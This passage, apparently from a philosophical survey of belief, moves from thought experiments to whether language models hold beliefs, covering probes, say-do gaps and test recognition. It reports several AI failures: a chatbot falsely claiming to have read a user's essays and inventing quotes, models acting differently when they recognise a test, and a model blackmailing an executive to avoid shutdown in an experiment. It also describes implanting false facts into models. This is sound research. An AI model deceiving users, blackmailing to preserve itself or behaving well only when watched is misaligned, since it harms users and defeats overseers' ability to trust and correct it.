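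A more extreme case might separate the two accounts. Suppose a villager has hidden her belief that the king is a coward so well that it no longer affects even her private thoughts and feelings, and nothing could bring it back, although the representation is still in her brain. Schwitzgebel must say that she no longer believes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish losing a representation from losing access to it, as when someone can't recall a name, so they could say that she still believes it. But most representationalists also require the representation to play the right role, and one that nothing can reach plays no role. Only someone who thinks storage is enough for belief has to disagree with Schwitzgebel about this case.

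### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson describes creatures that cannot act at all, unlike the villagers, who can act on their belief but choose not to. These creatures, the Weather Watchers, are rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts, hopes and beliefs, but their bodies have no means of producing behaviour, and Strawson says they are not even disposed to behave. One of them may see dark clouds, expect rain and be disappointed when it comes.

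A behaviourist must deny that a Weather Watcher expects anything. The behaviourist cannot reply that its dispositions are masked, because it has never had the muscles or nerves that those dispositions would require. Interpretationists face the same difficulty, because a Weather Watcher has no behaviour for them to interpret.

Schwitzgebel can count the Weather Watchers as believers even though they do not act, because they still have the dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions. He does not need to excuse them from acting, and "excuse" may be the wrong word, because it suggests a disposition that something keeps from showing.

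Representationalists can also call the Weather Watchers believers, but they have to be careful about what role they give belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people usually take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action. A Weather Watcher's beliefs have no such role, so something else has to distinguish its expecting rain from its hoping for rain. Inference and surprise can do this, since a Weather Watcher that expects rain may infer that the ground will soon be wet and will be surprised by a dry afternoon, whereas one that merely hopes for rain will only be disappointed. But a dispositionalist would cite the same inferences and reactions to draw the distinction.

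So the case of the Weather Watchers does not separate the two accounts of belief either. It is more of a threat to Evans's and Schellenberg's views about perception, which make action essential. Schellenberg would presumably reply, as she did about Peacocke's drifting creature, that nothing could represent space without the capacity to act.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions if the experiences are removed as well. A machine might be connected to a barometer, store sentences about the weather and infer others from them, but have no screen, printer or feelings. Fodor could say that it believes rain is coming, provided its sentences really are about rain. Schwitzgebel can hardly agree, because the machine does nothing and feels nothing. Its only remaining disposition is to pass from one inner state to another, and he would need a reason to call those states mental. Many people will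 share his doubt, but a representationalist can answer that they would feel differently if someone plugged in a printer, and that this would not give the machine new beliefs about the weather.

### The machine with a stored answer for everything

Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that is almost the opposite of the silent machine. It talks as sensibly as a person but does not reason. Block imagines that programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. If someone asks it whether beer keeps longer in a fridge, it answers correctly. Block says that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, since all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

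No one could build Block's machine. If the person has only 100 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns, there are 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations to store, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett has used this point to defend judging minds by their behaviour. Anything that could hold such a conversation would have to produce its answers in some cleverer way, so good conversation remains excellent *evidence* of thought. But a claim about what belief consists in has to hold for merely possible machines too, so Block needed only a machine that is possible in principle.

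Representationalists say that the machine believes nothing. It contains sentences about beer, but none of them plays the role of a belief. Each answer is stored separately for each conversation. If a fault changed its answer about beer in one conversation, its answers in the others would stay the same, and it would never detect the conflict. Nothing in the machine works the way the woman's representation of the beer does when her friend tells her the beer is gone.

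A behaviourist who counts only what Block's machine would type has to say that it believes whatever a person who gave those answers would believe. The behaviourist could object that the machine cannot go to a fridge, but Block's idea extends to a robot with a stored movement for every possible series of inputs. Behaviourists can either accept that such machines have beliefs or give up their view, and most philosophers think they should give it up.

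Schwitzgebel can agree with the representationalists that the machine does not fully believe anything, but for a different reason. He will say that it lacks a large part of the stereotype because it feels no surprise and has no conscious thoughts. Representationalists object that he cannot also count the way it finds its answers against it, since that is a deep fact about its workings.

This makes Block's machine the best of the three cases for separating the accounts, provided we change its list to include experiences as well as answers. Whenever the changed machine gives a reply, it also has the thoughts and feelings that would suit a person who gave it. For as long as the list lasts, its dispositions to speak, think and feel are those of a believer. Schwitzgebel therefore has to say that it believes beer keeps longer in a fridge, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have to deny this, because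 no stored belief about beer produces its answers and experiences.

It is hard to have a firm opinion about such a strange machine. Schwitzgebel could doubt that its experiences would count as thinking if each thought came separately from the list and none led to the next. But this objection would depend on how the machine produces its thoughts, and not only on which thoughts it is disposed to have.

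## Ascribing beliefs to language models from their behaviour

Nobody could build Block's machine, but many people now have long, sensible conversations every day with machines that run on language models. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers first adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts a vast collection of text well, then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its replies (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A language model is not a lookup machine, because it can memorise only a limited amount and it produces sentences that appear nowhere in its training text.

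In conversation, a model's behaviour is the text it writes. A model can also be connected to tools, and the whole system is then called an agent. Suppose an agent orders groceries for the woman with the beer in her fridge. Telling her that there is beer and leaving beer off the order are both behaviour, and the agent might do one without the other.

### The conditions for belief*

Schwitzgebel thinks that a believer is disposed to have certain experiences as well as to act in certain ways, so he can't say whether a model believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious. He does not expect researchers to agree about that for a long time. Meanwhile people will want a convenient way to say what a model is likely to do, and he offers them *belief\**, which requires the behavioural and related cognitive dispositions of belief but leaves consciousness open. A language model believes* that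 P if it meets five conditions:

1. It would consistently output P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly about P.
2. It would frequently output P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example when someone asks about Q and P supports Q.
3. It would rarely output the negation of P, or text that would be a claim of ignorance if a person had written it. The same goes for the negation of anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
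4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to write, it will commonly output Q or enter a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, a model meets the first condition if it answers "Paris" however the user words the question. This alone is weak evidence of belief, since an atlas also gives the right answer. For the second condition, a user might ask where a diplomat posted to the French government should look for a flat. The model should bring up Paris even though the user has not mentioned it. To meet the third, the model should not write that the capital is Lyon, that it does not know the capital, or that the Eiffel Tower is outside the French capital.

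The fourth condition requires the model to use the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If a user wants a rail tour of the capitals of Spain, France and Belgium, the model should put Paris on the route and then suggest hotels there. This is the only condition that mentions a state inside the model, and it describes that state only by the text it would lead to.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. The model should still say "Paris" when a user insists that the answer is Lyon, but not when the user shows it a credible report that the French government has moved. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. A model's weights also stay fixed during a conversation, so it may seem unclear how the model could respond to evidence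 at all. Goldstein and Levinstein answer in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the conversation itself changes what the model goes on to write. The model will forget the report when the conversation ends, but a person who forgot each day's news overnight would still have had beliefs about it during the day.

Schwitzgebel judges that on common knowledge such as this, models are stable enough and draw enough of the right conclusions to have the belief*. They did worse on other topics when he wrote. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Newer models may well do better on the periodic table, but the examples show that one has to ascribe beliefs*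 topic by topic. There is no sharp line between the topics on which a model has beliefs* and those on which it is too inconsistent to have them, and Schwitzgebel recommends asking only whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand.

The conditions presuppose that a model's sentences mean something. The account would be circular if they had meaning only because the model had beliefs. Stone and Stojnić argue that the sentences have their ordinary meanings, and can be true or false, even if the model has no mental states or intentions. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is an English sentence whoever or whatever produces it. Their view avoids the circularity and also explains why a true answer is such weak evidence of belief.

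A robot could fit more of the ordinary stereotype of belief than a chatbot does. Schwitzgebel imagines a robotic nurse's assistant that fetches pills from a drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it rolls to the old drawer, says that the pills are supposed to be there, and starts a search or calls for help. Almost anyone describing this would say what the robot thought. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually because it is hard to pronounce, and by then the meaning of "belief" will have changed.

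### Agents that write down what they know

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the boldest argument that existing systems have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant is a program wrapped around a language model, with a plain-English record of what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans. The program picks out the relevant entries and feeds them to the model, which writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited everyone in town and asked what they would like to do there.

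Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test these agents against the main theories of belief. The party planner is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, which is enough for dispositionalists who do not require experience. Its conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party, so interpretationists should also count it as a believer. The sentences in its file meet Fodor's requirements, since they can be true or false, cause behaviour, and mostly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The agent therefore has a language of thought, which is English. It also has beliefs by Lewis's method, because the programmers designed the file to play the roles that everyday psychology describes. The only exceptions are psychofunctionalism, whose defenders may object that the agent works too differently from a human being, and Schwitzgebel's view,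 which makes it a borderline believer if it is not conscious.

Most of this depends on the premise that a sentence in the agent's file plays the role of a belief. A shopping list on a fridge door also affects what a family buys, but it is not one of the family's beliefs. The sentence in the file differs from the list because the language model combines it with other sentences to decide what to do. Whether the sentence works as a belief therefore depends on how reliably the model does this. If the grocery agent's file says that there is beer in the fridge and the agent keeps ordering beer, the sentence is not working as a belief, however clearly it is written.

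Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to Schwitzgebel on consciousness with their own example about aliens. If aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. That seems to be what we would say. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would be giving the aliens the benefit of the doubt, and that someone who became certain the aliens felt nothing might hesitate to ascribe beliefs to them. Neither side can settle this, and it matters less to anyone who only wants to predict what the agent will do next.

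Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models, although Goldstein co-wrote both papers. They look for both internal representations and robust dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of the two. They argue that models have the representations, but leave open whether they have the dispositions. As evidence for the dispositions, they cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a test fails. As evidence against them, they note that users set the agents' goals, that an agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

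The first two points are not very strong. An employee's goals at work also come from someone else, and the files in Smallville show that programmers can add a memory. The most serious threat, as Goldstein and Levinstein say themselves, is instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

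They suggest two replies. One is that every session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem another agent wrote on Monday. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. The second reply is risky without further evidence, because if every inconsistency may be a lie, no pattern of text could count against the model having stable beliefs. The first reply is safer, but it fits a chess game better than a question about Paris, which gets the same answer in every session. It would be odd to suppose that millions of short-lived agents just happen to agree, and presumably they agree because they all run on the same weights.

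### Whether answering a question requires a belief

In a 2025 book manuscript, *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the strongest claim, that language models have beliefs, desires, intentions and the rest of cognition. They take no position on consciousness. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the argument starts from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. The argument is that nobody can answer a question without understanding it, believing something about it and intending to reply, so whatever justifies saying that a chatbot answers questions also justifies ascribing all the mental states that answering involves.

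The argument depends on the premise that chatbots answer questions in the sense that implies having these states. People also say that a blood test found an infection, but as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody concludes that the test looked for one. If a chatbot can output a true and relevant sentence without believing it, users may be right to say that it answered them, but it does not follow that it has the other states in the network. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a blood test cannot take follow-up questions, correct a misunderstanding or explain its answer. This is a good reply, but it relies on the wider pattern of behaviour that Schwitzgebel's conditions describe rather than on the single act of answering.

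Others think that a pattern of behaviour is not enough for belief, because belief aims at truth. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, observe that a false belief is defective simply for being false, while a woman who falsely imagines that she is a head chef has made no mistake. If a model has been trained only to predict text, its internal states function properly when they help it do so, whether or not they are true. Such a model would therefore have no beliefs, even if it represented the world accurately. Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because being true then becomes part of the function of the model's states.

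A weak point in this argument is that raters can reward only what *seems* true to them. In the research that Stone and Stojnić cite, non-expert raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake to one that corrected it. This finding need not mean that the model's states aim at approval, since schoolchildren also learn many facts by pleasing a teacher who is sometimes wrong, and they end up with beliefs. A dispositionalist would add that a model's training history does not matter once it meets all five conditions about Paris.

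### Quasi-belief and role-play

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a way to talk about models without settling any of this. He calls the systems we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes P. An interpretationist would call this belief, but Chalmers is only stipulating a meaning for a new word. Quasi-belief resembles belief*, except that Chalmers appeals to interpretation as a whole, while Schwitzgebel lists particular dispositions. Chalmers grants that models are inconsistent on some topics but thinks they have a consistent enough core to have many quasi-beliefs.

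The definition requires only that some interpretation fits well, which may be too easy to satisfy. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users, although it seems to differ from a language model in kind, not just in degree. Chalmers could reply, following Dennett, that an interpretation counts only if it explains the behaviour better than the machine's design does. ELIZA's short list of rules predicts its replies exactly, so ascribing desires to it adds nothing. No such list exists for a language model. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers can accept this, since he introduced the term to postpone that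 question.

A more troubling objection is that models play roles. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an example from the game of twenty questions. A person who invites others to guess an object has one in mind. A chatbot may answer "yes" and "no" just as confidently, but if the user regenerates its final reveal several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It played the part of someone with an object in mind although it had not settled on one.

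By contrast, the model gives the same answer about Paris however often one repeats the question, so the objection does not show that the model lacks stable dispositions on every topic. It does, however, raise the question of whose dispositions they are. A model playing a medieval monk will say that the sun goes round the earth, and nobody would infer that it believes* this, any more than they would of an actor. But an actor's performance can be compared with their behaviour offstage. If a chatbot's usual helpful manner is one more role, there may be no offstage behaviour to compare with it.

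A defender of belief* can treat the model's usual manner as the normal condition and the monk as an exception. This works if the monk's speeches stop when the user ends the game and the model can still say, when asked seriously, what astronomers think. Chalmers goes further and identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, so a conversation with a monk might have its own quasi-believer. This view fits the twenty questions example. In the Paris example, however, it splits one stable disposition among many conversations, the same awkward result that Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply has.

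### Arguments meant to debunk model minds

Sceptics often argue that a model's behaviour has a simpler explanation than a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses two strategies for arguing this. The first appeals to the model's failures. If a model had some ability, it should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so failure at a slightly altered task suggests that the model never had the ability. The second appeals to how the model works or how developers made it. On this view, a model trained to predict the next word does nothing but predict words, so there is no need to ascribe beliefs to it.

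They reply to the second strategy that two explanations can both be true. Neurons explain why the woman got up from her chair, and so does her belief about the beer. Predicting the next word after "2 + 2 =" is a task in arithmetic, so training on prediction could teach a model arithmetic. Moreover, the fact that a model predicts words would explain any output whatever and tells us nothing in advance about which ones to expect. (They concede that the strategy works better against reports of feelings. A model that learned from people's descriptions of pain would describe pain whether or not it felt any.)

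Their own positive view, "modest inflationism", is that people may ascribe undemanding mental states like belief to models, though not demanding ones like consciousness, unless there is special reason not to. The view depends on the premise that people's ordinary tendency to treat chatbots as having minds is evidence that they do. The obvious objection is that people responded to ELIZA in much the same way, and that developers have trained today's models to sound like people. If a model would sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it did, then sounding that way is not much evidence that it has them.

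This is a serious objection to ascribing belief, but it has less force against ascribing belief*. The five conditions require a model to produce the right text, so a model that sounds as though it meets them over thousands of varied questions does meet them. Grzankowski and colleagues want to claim more than this. They call a state an "F-belief" if it meets Fodor's requirements, and they regard F-beliefs as real mental states, though thinner than ours. But whether a model has states with the right content and causes depends on what happens inside it, which we can't learn from its users' habits.

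### Models that say one thing and do another

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. According to Stone and Stojnić, she sent links and it praised the essays warmly. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. A system that believed* it had read them should have been able to discuss their contents, and one that believed* it had not should have admitted this or tried to fetch them. ChatGPT did neither and instead wrote what a flattering editor might write, so it is doubtful that it had any stable belief* on the matter.

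A single conversation is weak evidence of a gap between what a language model says and what it does, but researchers have tested for such gaps systematically. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which pairs a question about what a model thinks with a question about what to do in a situation where that opinion, value or theory applies. The paper reports widespread mismatches across models and subjects. When the researchers trained models to change either their words or their deeds, the other changed little or unpredictably. They suggest that no single body of knowledge guides both.

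Representationalists appealed to a single stored representation to explain why one remark about the beer changed so many of the woman's dispositions. If what a model says and what it does change separately, it may have no single stored representation of what it values. But retraining a model is not much like telling someone a fact, so a closer comparison would be to tell the grocery agent mid-conversation that the beer has gone, and then see whether it both says so and orders more.

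Economists distinguish people's stated preferences from those their choices reveal. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to four widely used models. They asked each model to choose between two general principles, and then between two options in a concrete case where the principles conflicted. Minor changes to the wording of the case often reversed the choice. This looks like the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein. But people also endorse principles that they abandon in hard cases, so a mismatch between stated and revealed preferences is not by itself a sign that a model had no preference.

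*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2025) comes closest to the case of Juliet, the professor who argues sincerely for racial equality but reacts to her students as though she did not accept it. The researchers tested eight models that do well on direct questions about prejudice. One task was to match words with names or groups, and another was to make a choice about two people, such as which of them should study science. The researchers found widespread bias across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, in the same directions as in society.

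All three studies mostly compare what a model says with other things it says. The "deeds" are answers to questions about imagined situations, not actions such as placing orders or changing files. The studies undermine the assumption that one can learn how a model will act on its values by asking it what they are. But they concern values, preferences and associations more than plain facts, so they do not undermine the claim that a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France.

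### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

If observers can't rely on what a model says, they can watch what it does in tests. Suppose a model behaves honestly in 99 of 100 tests. If it behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, it will probably be honest about 99 per cent of the time in ordinary use. But if it recognises every test and this affects its behaviour, the result shows only how it behaves when it recognises a test. In ordinary use it could be honest always or hardly ever, and more tests of the same sort would not show which.

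A model that recognises tests could resemble C. B. Martin's live wire, which is fitted with a device that cuts the current whenever an inspector arrives. An inspector who accurately measured no current would still be mistaken in concluding that the wire is dead when no one is testing it.

Models can recognise many tests. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

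Recognising a test need not change what a model does, but an experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that it is sometimes associated with a large change. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, from which it could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

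The researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote and did not assign the conclusions at random. Whatever led the model to write that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely, so the figures do not prove that the conclusion caused the difference. They are still a good reason not to infer a general disposition from the average of all the runs.

When the model wrote that it was in a test and then acted differently, it may have shown a belief* that it was being tested. That state would have combined with whatever else guided the model to affect what it did, as a belief should. So the same behaviour that weakens the evidence about a model's other dispositions is some evidence that it has beliefs* about its situation. The weakening matters little in the Paris example, since a model has no obvious reason to name a different capital when nobody is testing it.

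### Missing evidence and in-between cases

A model's inconsistent behaviour is sometimes poor evidence of what it believes, rather than a sign that it half believes something. Grzankowski and colleagues use a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake may come from the form of its input rather than an inability to count. If the model counts correctly when someone types the letters separately, it was able to count even when it got the answer wrong.

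In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, because he is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother was the one who died. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Someone who makes this mistake does not half believe that Moses built the Ark. Likewise, if a model can correctly say who died in the crash, it would be hasty to conclude that it half believes the mother survived.

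To tell such failures from in-between cases, one can remove whatever might be interfering and see whether the rest of the cluster appears. If it does, something was masking the disposition or the test was a poor one. If the behaviour stays random however one asks, as with the waffles and the eggs, the model probably has no belief* on the question. In a real in-between case, the model reliably has one part of the dispositional stereotype and reliably lacks another. The models that reject social stereotypes when asked, yet follow them when choosing between two people, are good candidates. Better questions would not remove the conflict, because each set of answers is already stable in its own setting.

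If a model is honest in every test that it recognises, and nobody has seen how it behaves elsewhere, observers can't tell whether it is honest everywhere or only when watched. Calling it half honest would mistake their uncertainty for a fact about the model. To find out, they need to observe it in ordinary use, or in tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.

A lack of consciousness can also make a model an in-between case. On Schwitzgebel's view, a model that meets all five conditions about Paris is a clear case of belief*, but if it feels nothing, it is at best an in-between case of belief. Testing its answers about Paris would not change that, because the part of the stereotype it lacks is not behavioural.

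## Looking for beliefs inside language models

When a model's answers leave it unclear what the model would do unobserved, researchers can look inside it, which is much easier than looking inside a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can read every number in a model's computations, change any of them, and restart a conversation from the same state. They also think that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs. One can test whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by offering her a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, but this test doesn't carry over to a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not want it.

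### How a probe works

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, in a sentence into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists in a series of steps called layers. These numbers are the model's activations, and unlike its weights, they depend on the text. The list for the last word draws on all the words before it, so researchers often look there for signs of whether the model treats the sentence as true.

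A probe is a separate and much simpler program that receives the activations but not the sentence. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is the constant. Researchers train the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, adjusting the w's and b until the true sentences score close to 1 and the false ones close to 0.

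Real models have thousands of activations for each word at each layer, but two invented ones can show the steps. Suppose the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and the constant is −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 2 and −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" produces −1 and 1, the total is −1.5 and p is 0.18. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a sentence's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the sentence being true.

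*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94 per cent accuracy by reading layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B. A model that writes something false may therefore have had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found something similar in a model trained to forecast events. Its forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave did not match how often the events happened. Probes on its activations were substantially better calibrated. The title's claim that the model knows something it doesn't say goes a little further than this result, because a probe might itself learn to correct for a model's overconfidence.

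### Reading a state and changing it

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about whether a statement is true, but the model might never use that information. Similarly, an engineer could work out where a sound was by recording the signals in someone's auditory nerve, even if that person never used them to locate it.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which a process moves randomly among hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer would track the probability of each hidden state, and engineers call these probabilities the observer's "belief". A probe could read them accurately from the activations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. But when the researchers replaced the activations wholesale, the model's predictions did not change as they should have if it had been using these probabilities. This technical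 kind of belief is very different from believing that Paris is in France, but the result shows that a model may not use the information that a probe can accurately read from it.

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the activations and watch what the model writes. In the invented example, subtracting twice the probe's weights from the activations for "Paris is in France" changes them from 2 and −1 to −1 and −2. The total falls to −3, and p falls from 0.88 to 0.05. Moving the activations in this direction always lowers p, so the researchers have to check what the model writes to see whether it now treats the sentence as false.

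Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, asked a model whether statements were true or false while altering its activations. A change in the model's answers is better evidence of belief than an accurate probe. But the alteration could also change the answers just by making the model more likely to write the word "false".

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more revealing example. A user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model normally recommends the umbrella. Suppose researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper because that would at least give some protection. This is the effect that a change of belief should have. If the model recommended the apple or wrote nonsense, the researchers might just have damaged it.

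### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity.

*Accuracy* requires a probe's readings of the state to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know. For example, the state should separate "Paris is the capital of France" from "Penguins can fly". Accuracy is required because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well.

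Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. The true sentences on their list may also be the ones that are easy to verify online, or the ones that most Westerners believe. As with plus and quus, more than one interpretation fits every case checked so far. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell, whose sentences contained no negations. Once a set of sentences about common facts included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on it fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50.

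*Use* requires the model to work out what to write by relying on the state as one relies on a belief. The umbrella example meets this requirement, but the state in OLMo-2-1B does not. Use is generally hard to test because what a model does with a belief depends on what else is guiding it. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to deceive its users or inform them.

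*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. A state passes if "Paris is in France" reads as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, and if joining two sentences with "and" gives the same reading in either order. It fails if "Seven is larger than two" reads as true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" reads as false. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough either, because a consistent fiction would pass.

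*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work for every subject. A state passes if a direction found with sentences about cities also separates true from false sentences about plants. It fails if the direction works only for cities or points the opposite way for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model could represent truth about cities in one way and truth about plants in another, and a representationalist could still say it had beliefs about both.

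Azaria and Mitchell's probes may have failed partly because their training sentences were too uniform. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions connected with truth, a general one and one that also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Suppose that true sentences without a negation score +1 on both directions and false ones score −1 on both. Training a probe only on such sentences gives no basis for favoring either direction, so the probe may add the two scores, giving +2 for true sentences and −2 for false ones. Suppose also that on negated sentences the second score has the opposite sign from the first. The sum is then always 0, and the probe cannot distinguish true sentences from false ones.

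The criteria don't include stability over time, which Schwitzgebel requires for belief\*. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they leave this open until researchers can better track how a model's states change.

### Testing the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones and give the paper its title.

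Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models are strongly sensitive to truth, which meets the criterion of accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. When they trained the probes on varied data, they found directions that were consistent across topics, as uniformity requires. The results for single attention heads were especially encouraging. They conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

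The finding about use is the most important, because Goldstein and Levinstein had doubted whether earlier evidence established it. Moderate coherence is not a serious objection, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. The finding about uniformity is less helpful than it sounds, because a probe that needs varied training data to find a direction that works for many subjects may still fail on a subject missing from the data. The missing subjects will include those on which nobody knows the right answers, which are the ones where people would most like to know what a model believes.

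Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. Suppose a cook is almost sure that some mushrooms are safe, but throws them away because a mistake could kill someone. For the purpose of making dinner, she accepts that they are poisonous without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action, can concern any subject and has to be fairly coherent, but it varies with the context and the stakes, while belief responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede conclude that probes are too coarse to detect the difference, so researchers have to observe a model's behaviour in many contexts.

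This is a good objection to relying on a probe in a single setting. But researchers can vary the stakes and read the probe each time. If the reading stays the same while the model becomes more cautious, that suggests the model's belief has not changed.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined the two kinds of test by giving models false facts and then examining both their behaviour and their activations. One of the false facts was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers compared three ways of implanting it:

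- They put a persuasive description of the fact in the instructions that the model reads at the start of a conversation.
- They edited the particular weights connected with the fact.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents that supported the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

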